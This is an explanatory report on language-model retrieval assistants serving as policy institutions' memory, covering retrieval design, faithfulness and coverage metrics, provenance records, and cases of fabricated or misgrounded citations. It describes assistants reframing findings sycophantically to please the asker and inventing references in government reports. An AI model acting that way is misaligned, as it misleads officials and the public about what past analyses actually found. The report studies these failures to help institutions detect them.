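# Language models as the memory of policy institutions, and how they can distort past findings

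## Institutional memory and the assistants built to serve it

Institutional memory is what an organization can recall and use of its past decisions, findings and reasons. Some of it is recorded in files, some is built into routines, and some is known only to people who were there. A policy body is an organization that produces analysis for public decisions, such as a ministry, parliament, central bank or international agency. Much of its memory consists of past analyses (finished evaluations, forecasts and reviews), each with its evidence, caveats and occasionally a dissent.

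In the last few years, many policy bodies have added language models to these records so that officials can type a question and get a written answer instead of a list of files. They usually use a retrieval assistant, in which a search engine finds passages in a document collection and a language model writes an answer from them. The answer can be wrong even when every document in the archive is intact. It can lose the link between a claim and its source, so that nobody can tell which version of which report the claim came from (lost provenance). The search can return an unrepresentative part of the record (selective retrieval). A model can change the strength or scope of a finding by shortening it, once or repeatedly (summarization drift). It can also change the wording to suit what the asker seems to want, without any new evidence (sycophantic reframing).

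An invented case makes these easier to tell apart. A labour ministry evaluated a job-training programme in 2014 and found that it raised participants' earnings by 4% after two years. The effect appeared only in cities, the evaluators had medium confidence in it, and one of them dissented. A follow-up in 2019 found that the effect had faded. Now a new minister favours the programme, and an official asks the ministry's assistant what the ministry has learned about it. Because the case is invented, readers have the complete record and can check any answer against it.

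### Where an organization keeps what it knows

James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson wrote the standard account, *Organizational Memory*, in 1991. They defined organizational memory as stored information from an organization's history that can bear on present decisions. They named five places inside the organization where it is stored: individuals; culture, or shared ways of seeing and talking about problems; "transformations", the procedures that turn inputs into outputs; "structures", the roles people fill; and "ecology", the physical layout of the workplace. External archives, such as former employees and newspapers, store information outside the organization.

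In the invented ministry, the economist who ran the 2014 study is one such store. The template for later evaluations may be another, if somebody added a question about rural areas after 2014 and it has stayed since, though nobody remembers why. A retrieval assistant searches documents, which Walsh and Ungson treated largely as an aid to individual memory, and has no direct access to either store.

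In *Institutional Memory as Storytelling* (2020), Jack Corbett, Dennis Grube and colleagues examined four policy cases, in housing, energy, family violence and justice, from the UK, Australia and New Zealand. They argued that institutional memory consists of competing stories about what happened and why, told by people across departments, agencies and outside partners, rather than a single fixed stock. On this view, there are at least two memories of the 2014 evaluation. The programme team remembers it as proof that training works, while the finance ministry remembers it as finding a small urban effect that disappeared.

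If they are right that an institution has no single memory, no assistant can be faithful to it. That seems correct, but it matters less for written findings than for the history of a reform. People can tell different stories about whether the 2014 programme succeeded, but if the evaluators wrote "4%", "cities only" and "medium confidence", a reader can check an assistant's answer against the page.

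An assistant changes who assembles the story of the past. *Prompting The Past* (Varone, Bolici and Crowston, 2026), a short theoretical paper, starts from Walsh and Ungson's picture of retrieval as shared work, in which people consult colleagues, look for documents and infer norms from routines. A generative model gives them a finished interpretation instead of pointers they must piece together. Varone and colleagues expect this to make the past look more settled than the evidence warrants, and to make officials less likely to return to the originals or ask for a rival reading. They also describe a loop in which officials act on the model's reconstruction and file the result, which becomes material for the next retrieval. They call the end state "pseudo-organizational memory". This is a fairly precise hypothesis, but the paper has no data of its own to test it.

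### Why policy bodies forget

Staff turnover is the cause with the clearest numbers. The Centre for Public Impact, in *Can Generative AI solve a 300-year-old government challenge?*, cites figures from the Institute for Government, a London think tank: 13.6% of UK civil servants change department or leave the service each year, and as many as 45% of senior civil servants can leave a department. If the 13.6% rate held steady and applied equally to all staff, about 48% of a department's staff would remain after five years and about 17% after twelve, the time between the invented 2014 evaluation and 2026. Departures aren't spread evenly, and if newer staff leave faster than long-serving staff, more long-serving staff will remain than this estimate suggests. Even so, the evaluator who dissented has probably left the department.

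Reorganization separates a finding from the unit responsible for it. The UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) ran a trial of an AI assistant from December 2024 to March 2025. In July 2026 the government replaced the department with a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The evaluation of the trial, DBT (2026), was published in September 2026 with a note explaining the change of name. An official looking for the evaluation in ten years will need to know both department names.

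Ministers also often last only a couple of years in a post and want programmes of their own. The Institute for Government counted 40 programmes and organizations that UK governments had set up over 40 years to close the gap between rich and poor regions. The Centre for Public Impact extended the count to the Levelling Up White Paper of 2022, the next plan for the same problem, and found 44 programmes in 47 years, or a new one about every thirteen months. In the White Paper, the government conceded that earlier efforts had mostly been short-term and badly coordinated. The number is better evidence that programmes are short-lived than that governments forget, though the Centre reads it as a sign of failing memory. A government can remember its predecessor's scheme and still close it. Even so, a programme that lasts three years rarely stays open long enough for anyone to learn whether a two-year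 earnings effect holds up in year five.

Poor records make all of this worse. Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public management, observed in *Institutional Amnesia* (2000) that public bodies seemed to be losing their memory while they were buying computers to store more information. He blamed constant restructuring and staff rotation, the move to electronic media that nobody maintained, and a management culture with little interest in the past. Alastair Stark, in *Explaining Institutional Amnesia in Government* (2019), traced what happened to the lessons that official inquiries drew after crises. He looked beyond formal records to the people and informal habits that preserve those lessons or allow them to be forgotten.

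The state of the files also limits what any assistant can do. By the Centre for Public Impact's count, the UK's national archives offered more than 9 million items for download and had 23 million more still to digitize, so an index of everything downloadable would have covered about 28% of the total. The Centre still hoped for a chatbot that would save policymakers weeks of redoing another department's work. Its example was the investment bank Morgan Stanley, whose research was already mostly machine-readable, which is true of few ministries' files.

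### From a question to a cited answer

Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the basic design in 2020, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and most people now shorten the name to RAG. Before anyone asks a question, software converts each document to plain text and cuts it into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, often with some overlap so that a sentence on the border stays whole in one of them. DSIT, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, warned in its public record of the assistant Redbox that the conversion could lose headings, tables and footnotes. If the ministry's evaluators put "urban sites only" in a footnote under a table, that caveat may be gone before any search begins.

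An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The passages and their vectors together form the index. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the search measures how nearly the question vector q and each passage vector p point the same way:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

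A value of 1 means the same direction and a value of 0 means no relation. In a simplified example with two-number vectors, the official's question, "Did the training programme raise earnings?", might be (0.8, 0.6). The passage with the 4% result might be (0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.96. The dissent concerns how the evaluators chose their comparison group and hardly mentions earnings, so it might be (0, 1), which scores 0.6. The dissent scores lower because it is less similar to the question, and the formula does not account for how much a passage matters.

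Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two lists of results, because embeddings tend to blur exact names, dates and reference codes. A slower model called a re-ranker, which takes the question and one passage together and scores the pair, may then reorder the best few dozen results.

Finally, the software pastes the top passages into the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages and to cite them. If the 2014 evaluation is 40,000 words long and the system passes on ten passages of 300 words each, the prompt contains about 7.5% of the document. The model writes from those passages and from whatever it absorbed in training, since the instruction discourages outside material but can't exclude it. Citations need separate engineering. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot*, a project note on the early version of Redbox, describes the same process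 of retrieving chunks and generating an answer, and the NHS team's main contribution was ensuring that the answers gave references and that these came through correctly.

Two developments have loosened this scheme. One is the agent, a model that uses search as a tool, issuing queries and reading the results until it produces an answer. An agent that finds the 2014 evaluation can then search for later work on the same programme and find the 2019 follow-up, which a single search for "raise earnings" might rank low. The selection then depends on the model's successive queries as well as on a similarity score. Two officials who word the same question differently may lead the agent to run different searches.

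The other is the long-context model, which can take whole documents in its prompt. The models that DSIT listed for Redbox in 2025 accepted between 128,000 and 1 million tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the largest could take about 750,000 words. The whole 2014 evaluation, including the dissent, would fit without being cut up. But an archive can be too large. The UK Parliament adds about 500 pages of transcript to its record every day, and at 500 words a page, three days of transcript would fill the million-token window. A person or a program therefore still has to choose what goes into the prompt, though they choose whole documents instead of passages.

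### What is in use in 2026

The UK has the longest public record, though a confusing one. Redbox, built by the government's in-house Incubator for AI, was for a while the best-known assistant in any civil service. In February 2025 it had about 2,000 users and processed 7,000 documents. But it provided little institutional memory. According to DSIT's record, it worked on documents each user supplied and kept them for 30 days. Redbox could help an official read the 2014 evaluation, but the official first had to know that it existed, find it and upload it.

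The Incubator retired Redbox at the end of 2025, explaining on its project page, *Building better government*, that commercial products, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, had become widely available in departments. The page reports more than 6,000 users and 150,000 chats over the tool's life. The trade department kept its own version going. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes a successor that gives page-level citations and offers separate tools for particular jobs in place of an open chat box. One of these tools, still in development in February 2026, is a planner for trade negotiations that draws on precedents, which brings it closer to memory in the sense used here.

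A second group of British tools searches the public record. Parlex covers parliamentary debates, written questions and committee hearings, but it is unclear whether it is still running. The Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported in May that a letter from the minister Ian Murray listed Parlex and Redbox among the pilots the department had closed. In July the Incubator's page still listed over 700 active users for Parlex. The service may have continued after the pilot closed, or the page may have been out of date. The Incubator has also released a connector, Parliament MCP, that lets other language models search Hansard, the official transcript. Its sister tool Lex does the same for 1.5 million sections of legislation and 63,000 court cases. Officials can attach these tools to whatever agent they already use,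 which makes the memory a data source that many assistants share.

Less is public about the US State Department's StateChat. *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a Nextgov/FCW page sponsored by two technology vendors in October 2026, describes it as an internal generative AI platform in use across the department. The page also reports that the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI, which is not a count of StateChat users. It mentions no search over diplomatic cables or past analyses, so this report treats StateChat as a general assistant that may or may not serve as memory.

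Japan has linked Gennai, the government's closed AI environment, to a task that depends on institutional memory: answering questions from the Diet, the national parliament. Members submit questions before sittings, and ministry staff must then draft accurate and consistent answers, according to Apolitical, a platform for public servants. The Digital Agency expects about 180,000 officials to have access to Gennai during fiscal 2026, according to its *Government AI GENAI*.

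One Gennai app searches past parliamentary answers for officials. The Digital Agency's *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026) suggests that it works much like an agent. The model extracts several keywords from a question in ordinary language, searches the minutes for various combinations of them, ranks the exchanges it finds by relevance and summarizes them. In the agency's demonstration, an official asks whether a baby's identity card needs a photograph. The software also searches for "under one year old", finds the relevant exchange, and reports that only infants under one are exempt.

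On October 30, 2026 the agency added a prototype that covers the whole job of preparing Diet answers. The prototype analyses the question, searches past answers, drafts a reply, predicts follow-up questions and checks for contradictions, according to *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Full service is planned for the Diet session that opens in January. Officials remain responsible for the final text, according to News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*. One minister, Matsumoto, has said that staff draft his Diet answers with Gennai and check the facts before he reviews and approves the result, the South Korean news site Digital Today reports. He could not quantify how much of the process was done by AI.

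Past Diet answers are an institutional memory of what the government said, and the stated purpose of searching them is to avoid contradicting it. If a minister in the invented case had told parliament in 2015 that training raises earnings, a check against past answers would favour repeating the claim, whatever the 2019 follow-up found. The Digital Agency also plans to use Gennai to capture knowledge that was never written down. Its May status report, *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), describes turning the know-how of individual officials into "skills" for AI agents and sharing them across the whole government. In Walsh and Ungson's terms, that would move memory out of individuals and into procedures.

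The World Bank's ImpactAI has the most fully documented pipeline of these tools. Wang's *ImpactAI* describes a curated database of randomized trials in which every study has a structured record of its sector, type of intervention, outcomes, location, study design, population and effect size. Given a question such as "What is the evidence on cash transfers and women's empowerment in South Asia?", the system first infers which of those fields the question concerns. It then searches by vectors and keywords, and uses the records to filter and re-rank the results. Next it puts the effect sizes on a common scale and averages them with a random-effects model, which gives more precise studies more weight while allowing the true effect to differ from place to place. A language model writes the answer only after these steps, with a citation for each claim and a note where the evidence is thin.

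This design should preserve some details better than plain passage search. A qualifier such as "cities only" has a good chance of surviving if location is a field in the record. A dissent is less likely to survive, because none of the fields that Wang lists would hold one. The averaging step also produces a number that appears in no source document, so the system is adding new analysis as well as retrieving old findings. Wang describes how the team evaluates retrieval, accuracy and the averaging, but gives no scores. The European Parliament's archive assistant is another variant, which works on the institution's own historical documents.

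All of these assistants also affect the people who use them. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* observes that junior officials have traditionally built their first expertise by gathering and synthesizing old evidence, the work that language models take over most easily. The paper suggests reserving some of it for juniors or finding them another way to learn. Otherwise, an assistant could improve access to the archive while reducing what officials know themselves, and fewer of them would know the 2014 evaluation well enough to notice a wrong answer about it.

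## What it means to preserve a past analysis faithfully

An assistant preserves a past analysis faithfully if a person who reads only its answer learns the same findings as a careful reader of the original, at the same strength and scope, with the caveats and dissents relevant to the question. That person must also be able to find the original and check the answer against it.

A faithful answer reports what the old analysis found, even if the finding was wrong. Suppose the 2014 evaluators chose a bad comparison group, as the dissenter thought, and the real gain in earnings was 1%. The faithful answer is still 4%, the ministry's figure. An assistant that answered "1%" would give the real gain but misreport the ministry's finding. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models keep to a supplied document separately from how well they answer factual questions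 from memory, and models can be much better at one than the other. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62% on the first and 31% on the second.

Faithfulness is also separate from relevance. Ford, Rane and Leavy (2026), in *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, built a retrieval assistant over 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions and asked it to compare the AI strategies of Egypt and India. The assistant found plenty on Egypt but very little on India, and stated this in its answer. The answer scored 0.86 for faithfulness and 0.0 for relevance. An honest answer will sometimes score low on relevance, but an official would still be better off with this one than with an invented Indian strategy.

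Preserving an analysis faithfully takes much more than storing it. The 2014 evaluation could sit undamaged on a server for fifty years while every official who asks about the programme gets an answer based on a press release.

### An argument with six premises

One can write the case for trusting an assistant's account of a past analysis as an argument:

1. The right version of the analysis is in the index.
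2. The search finds it, along with any later work that bears on it.
3. The answer reports it correctly, with its caveats.
4. Later rewriting, say from answer to briefing to speech, does not change it.
5. The answer does not depend on who asks.
6. The reader can trace the answer to its source, and does.
7. **Thus:** what the reader comes to believe about the analysis matches what the analysis says.

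The argument needs all six premises to hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time. For all six to hold together 90% of the time, each would have to hold about 98.3% of the time. The 90% rate for each premise is illustrative, and real rates will differ from premise to premise.

The assumption that the steps fail independently is doubtful. Without it, six steps that each work 90% of the time could have any overall success rate from 40%, if no two failures ever fall on the same question, to 90%, if they always do. Shared causes of failure raise the overall rate. Suppose four fifths of questions concern clear, well-filed reports on which every step works 98% of the time, and one fifth concern badly scanned reports on which every step works 58% of the time. Each step still averages 90%, but the overall rate is now about 72%.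 For the badly scanned reports, however, all six steps work only about 4% of the time.

When a search of the archive returns poor results, a model can give an answer that looks fine but isn't based on the archive. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on answering scientific questions from retrieved text. When the retrieved text was noisy, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from what they had learned in training. GPT-5.5 had the highest relevance score, 0.756, but scored only 0.417 on whether the documents it cited supported its claims. The team's own pipeline, which corrected its retrieval and citations, scored 0.758 on the same citation measure but lost points on some of the contest's official metrics.

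The last premise differs from the rest because a reader who opens the 2014 evaluation can correct an earlier mistake. Multiplying the six numbers therefore overstates the danger for diligent readers, at least for mistakes they can find by checking the source.

Multiplying the rates does not require the steps to be independent if each rate is measured only on cases where the earlier steps succeeded. The overall rate equals the rate at which the index contains the right version, times the rate at which the search finds that version when it is there, times the rate at which the answer reports it properly when the search has found it, and so on. This suggests testing each step on the cases that passed the earlier steps. Most published tests cover only the reporting step.

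### Counting supported claims

The standard measure of that step is a fraction:

faithfulness = claims in the answer that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Counting claims by hand is slow, so a second language model, called the judge, usually does it. Ford and colleagues used a common evaluation toolkit, RAGAs, with GPT-4 as the judge. The judge splits an answer into single claims and checks whether the five passages that the assistant worked from support each one. The software divides the number of supported claims by the total and averages the result over all the questions. The "source" in this test is therefore a handful of retrieved passages, not the whole document or archive.

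Suppose the ministry's assistant answers: "The ministry evaluated the programme in 2014. Participants' earnings rose by 4%. The evaluators measured this after two years. The effect appeared only in cities. The evaluators had medium confidence in it." The evaluation supports all five claims, so the answer scores 5/5 = 1.0. But the answer leaves out the dissent and the 2019 follow-up, and a minister about to expand the programme would probably most need to know about the follow-up.

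The fraction of claims that are true doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, and padding raises it. An answer with one false claim among five scores 0.8. If the model adds five trivial true claims, such as that the ministry published the report or that the report has an appendix, the score rises to 0.9 even though the false claim remains.

### Counting what is missing

Coverage fills the gap:

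coverage = important points that the answer reports ÷ all important points in the source

The 2014 evaluation has five points that matter here: the 4% gain, the two-year horizon, the restriction to cities, the medium confidence and the dissent. The answer reports all but the dissent, so its coverage is 0.8. If "the source" means everything the ministry knows about the programme, the 2019 follow-up becomes a sixth point and coverage drops to 0.67. If it means only the passages that the search returned, and the search missed both the dissent and the follow-up, coverage is 1.0. The measure is only as reliable as the list of points, which someone who knows the subject has to write. A count also treats all points alike, though omitting the follow-up is far more harmful than omitting the two-year horizon.

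*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) tests models on Formula 1 strategy, where software can list all the facts an explanation ought to contain because timing data records every pit stop, tyre change and finishing position. On questions in Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest faithfulness, with support for 89% of its claims, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had support for 82% of its claims and covered 84% of the facts, making nearly twelve claims per answer to Grok's four. In English, however, Grok covered 84%, more than any other off-the-shelf model in the comparison, so a model's coverage in one language is poor evidence of its coverage in another.

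Telling a model to leave nothing out can make it omit more. When Santillana gave five models this instruction, with a list of the kinds of fact to include, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the models improved. It isn't clear why the instruction backfired, and the facts tested, such as pit stops, are very different from policy caveats. Still, the result is a reason to test an instruction like "include all caveats" before relying on it. Policy bodies rarely have a complete list of facts to test against. Among the systems described earlier, the World Bank's ImpactAI comes closest, with its structured study records.

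Faithfulness is reduced by misstatements, which are claims the source doesn't support, such as "earnings rose by 14%" when the source says 4%. Coverage is reduced by omissions, which are points the answer fails to report. These errors are harder to separate than the two formulas suggest, because an omission can also create a misstatement. "Training raised earnings by 4%" omits the words "in cities" and so makes a claim about the whole country that the evaluators never made. A strict judge would mark it as unsupported, while a lenient one would find "4%" in the passage and accept it. Leaving out the dissent, by contrast, is only an omission, because it doesn't make any remaining sentence false.

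Readers who check citations are more likely to catch a wrong number than an omission. If "4%" has become "14%" in an answer, they will see the error on the cited page. An omitted dissent has no citation, so they will find it only by reading further than they would have reason to from the answer alone.

### What the published scores measure

The assistant for AI regulation that Ford and colleagues built had an average faithfulness of 0.87, so about one in eight claims in a typical answer lacked support in the retrieved passages. This score doesn't measure whether the answers were correct or complete. The average also leaves out one of the 50 questions, because the software failed to recognize which jurisdiction it concerned and retrieved nothing, so there was nothing to score. Counting that question as a zero would lower the average only to about 0.85, but leaving it out means the score doesn't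 reflect the search's worst failure.

In the same test, the score was only a loose guide to the quality of a single answer, so an official who saw nothing else could reject a good one. When asked what Article 17 of the EU's data protection law says, the assistant correctly described the right to erasure and three conditions for it. The answer scored 0.5 because the search had returned sentence fragments that didn't contain enough to support it. The judge was arguably right, since the model must have got some of the answer from somewhere else.

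*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) tested five retrieval methods on 250 biomedical questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing all the answers. Faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 for every method, and rose to 0.978 when the model was given no documents at all. A separate score for whether the retrieved passages contained what the answer needed varied more, from 0.775 to 0.887. Faithfulness barely changed between methods because it is judged only against the passages retrieved.

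Bal and Puhan explain this as an artefact of the metric. Their toolkit, DeepEval, counts a claim as faithful unless the passages contradict it, so every claim counts as faithful when there are no passages. The answers produced without retrieval were much worse by other measures, with relevance at 0.287 compared with roughly 0.66 to 0.70 with retrieval. In the ministry's case, an invented claim that trainees' health also improved would pass this test if the passages never mentioned health, but it would fail under the formula above because no passage supports it. A policy body that buys an assistant with a faithfulness score of 0.95 should ask which of these rules produced the score. It should also ask which model did the judging, because in this study GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers.

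*MuninAI* (2026), a paper on an AI agent system for small research groups, handles the same situation more sensibly by giving no faithfulness score to a model that retrieves nothing, even though that model answered 34% to 41% of the questions correctly. With ordinary retrieval, the two models tested scored 0.29 and 0.28 for faithfulness. Letting them choose and reread passages raised the scores to 0.63 and 0.54.

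The scores don't show that these systems are a third as faithful as Bal and Puhan's, because the questions, models and judges all differ. The judge in *MuninAI* also gives no credit for a claim that needs two passages together to support it. The most useful sentence an assistant could write for the minister, "the 4% gain found in 2014 had faded by 2019", could therefore get no credit if the gain is in one report and the fading is in another.

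### How the latest models do

FACTS Grounding is probably the most useful current test of whether a model keeps to a document. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each with a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. The documents run to about 24,000 words and cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. A response passes only if it properly addresses the request and the judges find every claim grounded in the document. Requiring every claim to be grounded is much stricter than averaging over claims. If each of a model's claims independently had a 97% chance of being grounded, only 74% of its ten-claim responses would meet this requirement.

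The best models have scored at about that level. At the launch the top score was 83.6%. In the second version, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts but changed the judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2% in December 2025. Because the judges changed, the drop doesn't show that models got worse. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 was first with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Newer models have since replaced it, but they don't necessarily score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, down from GPT-5's 69.6%. A ministry's assistant may therefore become less faithful when its supplier upgrades the underlying model.

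The judges are a weak point. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 responses, of which the humans had accepted about 79%. The two judges they chose agreed with the humans 76% and 72% of the time, less often than a judge that accepted everything would have. They reasonably picked these two for being better balanced, since a judge that accepts everything is useless. But the published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses and GPT-5 caught 46, so differences of a few points between models probably deserve little weight.

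FACTS Grounding also gives the model the right document, so it doesn't test the index or the search. It checks whether a response addresses the request and rejects empty ones, such as a summary of wind power's drawbacks that mentions only "some challenges". But an answer that covered the 2014 evaluation well and left out the dissent would most likely pass. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported material to summaries. It now uses a larger and harder set of documents, which should separate strong models better, but it still doesn't count omissions.

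Agents that run their own searches can also fail to use what they find. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had a judge check whether small search agents used the text they had just retrieved in the next step of their reasoning. On questions that needed several documents, the best agent did so 59% of the time. The agents officials use now are far stronger, so the percentage won't carry over to them. But agents that scored well for correct answers did not reliably score well for using their evidence, and that finding probably will carry over.

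*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) provides the newest results, on a harder task. It compares agents' conclusions with those of published Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical questions. In September 2026, the best of seven recent models was GPT-6.1 Sol. More than half of what it stated did not match the reviews (factual precision of 0.44), and it missed more than half of what they contained (recall of 0.45). Its combined score was 0.41, up from 0.34 for the best model when the benchmark was first released.

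The low scores apply when the original report is missing from the index and the assistant infers what the institution found. On this evidence, it would be wrong about half the time. An assistant that has the report has an easier task, because it only has to repeat the report's conclusion.

### When later work contradicts the old finding

If we define faithfulness by reference to the original analysis, it seems unclear whether a faithful answer may say that later research has refuted an old finding.

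A language model may mention a later finding when it reports an earlier one, provided that it keeps the two apart. "The 2014 evaluation found a 4% gain after two years; a 2019 follow-up found that the effect had faded" is faithful to both documents. "The ministry found in 2014 that training raises earnings only temporarily" misrepresents both, because it attributes to the 2014 evaluation something nobody knew until 2019. The model should also be careful about calling the earlier finding "refuted". A gain that had faded by 2019 may still have been 4% after two years, so the follow-up limits the earlier finding without overturning it. Refuting it would take something like a reanalysis showing that the dissenter was right about the comparison group. Even then, it is usually safest to name the later document and report its conclusion, unless the ministry has formally withdrawn the old one.

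Whether the answer must mention the later work depends on the question. If an official asks what the ministry has learned about the programme, an answer without the follow-up is incomplete. An auditor who asks what the ministry knew in 2015 needs the 2014 evaluation as it stood, because mixing in later findings could make a reasonable decision look careless. Dating each finding helps both readers see what was known and when.

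The case also shows a fault in how judges are set up. If the model adds the sentence about 2019 to the five-claim answer, a judge who has only the 2014 evaluation will mark that sentence as unsupported. The score falls from 1.0 to 5/6, or 0.83, even though the answer is now more useful and more honest. If the judge has both reports, the score returns to 1.0. If the follow-up is not in the archive and the model recalls it from training, the judge should still mark the sentence as unsupported until somebody finds the document, and the answer should label it as coming from outside the record.

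## Provenance: knowing which document an answer rests on

Archivists use "provenance" to mean which office made a record, in the course of what work, and who has held it since. They keep each office's records together, separate from other offices' papers on the same subject. They also try to preserve original order, the arrangement the office used, because the documents filed around a record often help readers understand it. In the invented ministry, the evaluation unit filed the dissenter's memo directly behind the 2014 evaluation, so anyone who pulls the file sees both. A retrieval assistant's index loses that arrangement unless somebody records it, because the software cuts both documents into passages and scores each passage separately.

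Custody matters because anyone who has held a record could have altered it, by accident or on purpose. An archivist who can account for every holder has good grounds for calling the record authentic. This means that it is the document its label describes, by the named author and from the stated date, though its findings may still be wrong.

### A provenance record for one sentence

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard for describing provenance in data. PROV has three basic categories. Entities are things such as a report, a passage or a sentence. Activities are processes that use or produce entities, such as evaluating a programme or generating an answer. Agents are the people, organizations or programs responsible. Standard relations connect them. For example, an activity "used" an entity, or one entity "was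 derived from" another.

Suppose the ministry's assistant writes, "Participants' earnings rose by 4% after two years." A full record for that sentence might look like this:

| Part of the record | PROV category | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Entity | The sentence itself, and its place in the answer |
| Passage | Entity | Page 31, paragraph 2, with the exact text that entered the prompt |
| Document | Entity | Evaluation of the job-training programme, final version, November 2014, with a hash of the file |
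| Related documents | Entities | Draft of September 2014; dissenting memo; follow-up of 2019 |
| Author | Agent | The ministry's evaluation unit |
| Search | Activity | The query, the date of the index, and the ten passages returned |
| Answer | Activity | Model and version, instructions, date and time |
| Asker | Agent | An official in the minister's office |
| Reliance | None | Unknown: nobody tested whether the model took the figure from page 31 |

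A hash is a short string that software computes from a file. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches.

The last row is there because PROV treats use and derivation as different relations. The software can record that the model used page 31, meaning that page 31 was in the prompt, but it can't observe whether the sentence was derived from that page. A developer who fills in the derivation link automatically is therefore recording a guess as a fact.

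*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes an open specification for records of this kind, with source versions, hashes and the system's configuration. If a measurement is unavailable, the software must leave the field empty and give a reason rather than enter a zero. Ozturk and Aydiner both work for the organization that develops the first system built to the specification, and they haven't yet tested whether anyone can restore the evidence behind an answer after an update. But one of their internal results shows why a record needs the text that entered the prompt as well as the search results. In 118 of 221 selected cases, an older version of their software dropped the text containing the right answer before it reached the prompt, although a log of the search alone would have listed that text as found.

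A reader can ask three things about a citation: whether the document exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model relied on it. Suppose a model gives a figure of 4% and cites page 31 of a report. If that page is about an unrelated topic, such as enrolment, the document exists but doesn't support the claim. If the page does give the 4%, the model may still have drawn the figure from a newspaper article in its training data and then attached the matching page. In that case, the document supports the claim, but the model didn't rely on it.

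### Documents that do not exist

Australia's employment department commissioned Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients, and published the review in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. In a corrected version published in October, Deloitte removed the invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that its team had used GPT-4o. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations had not changed. If so, the recommendations had never depended on the invented references, and a reader who traced those references would not have learned what the recommendations were based on.

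*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Deloitte's health-care report for a Canadian province cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments, including South Africa's. *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (Crosscheck, 2026) reports that a US federal judge found the health department had built its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. Crosscheck adds that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence that the department did not have.

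People put these references into new reports, and none of the cases involved an assistant searching an archive. An assistant that can cite only the passages its search returned has less opportunity to invent a document. But these reports may later become part of the archive an assistant searches. If the Australian department's archive still holds the July version of Deloitte's review, an assistant could accurately report a false reference from it and correctly cite the review as the source.

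Software can check most of this. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work, and 3% to 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. When three models were allowed to check their own links before finishing an answer, dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a roundup from a site that tracks withdrawn research, ran the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

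That may turn out to be right for the public web. But the Wayback Machine has no copies of a ministry's internal files, so the ministry would have to check citations against its own register of documents and keep that register current. If a reorganization breaks the link to a real report, someone who only tries the link may mistake the report for an invented one.

### Real documents that do not support the claim

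*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this problem. In spring 2024, the researchers put 202 legal questions to three commercial retrieval assistants for legal research: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so they could not pick the ones that produced the worst answers. The questions covered general legal research, rules that vary by court or have changed over time, simple facts about cases, and questions built on a false premise. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. On a sample of 48 answers, a separate grader agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

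Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support a key claim. They called the second kind "misgrounded". A response that declined to answer or gave no sources counted as incomplete. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions, incomplete on 18% and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42%, incomplete on 25% and hallucinated on 33%. A tool can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to 62%, so by these figures nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations.

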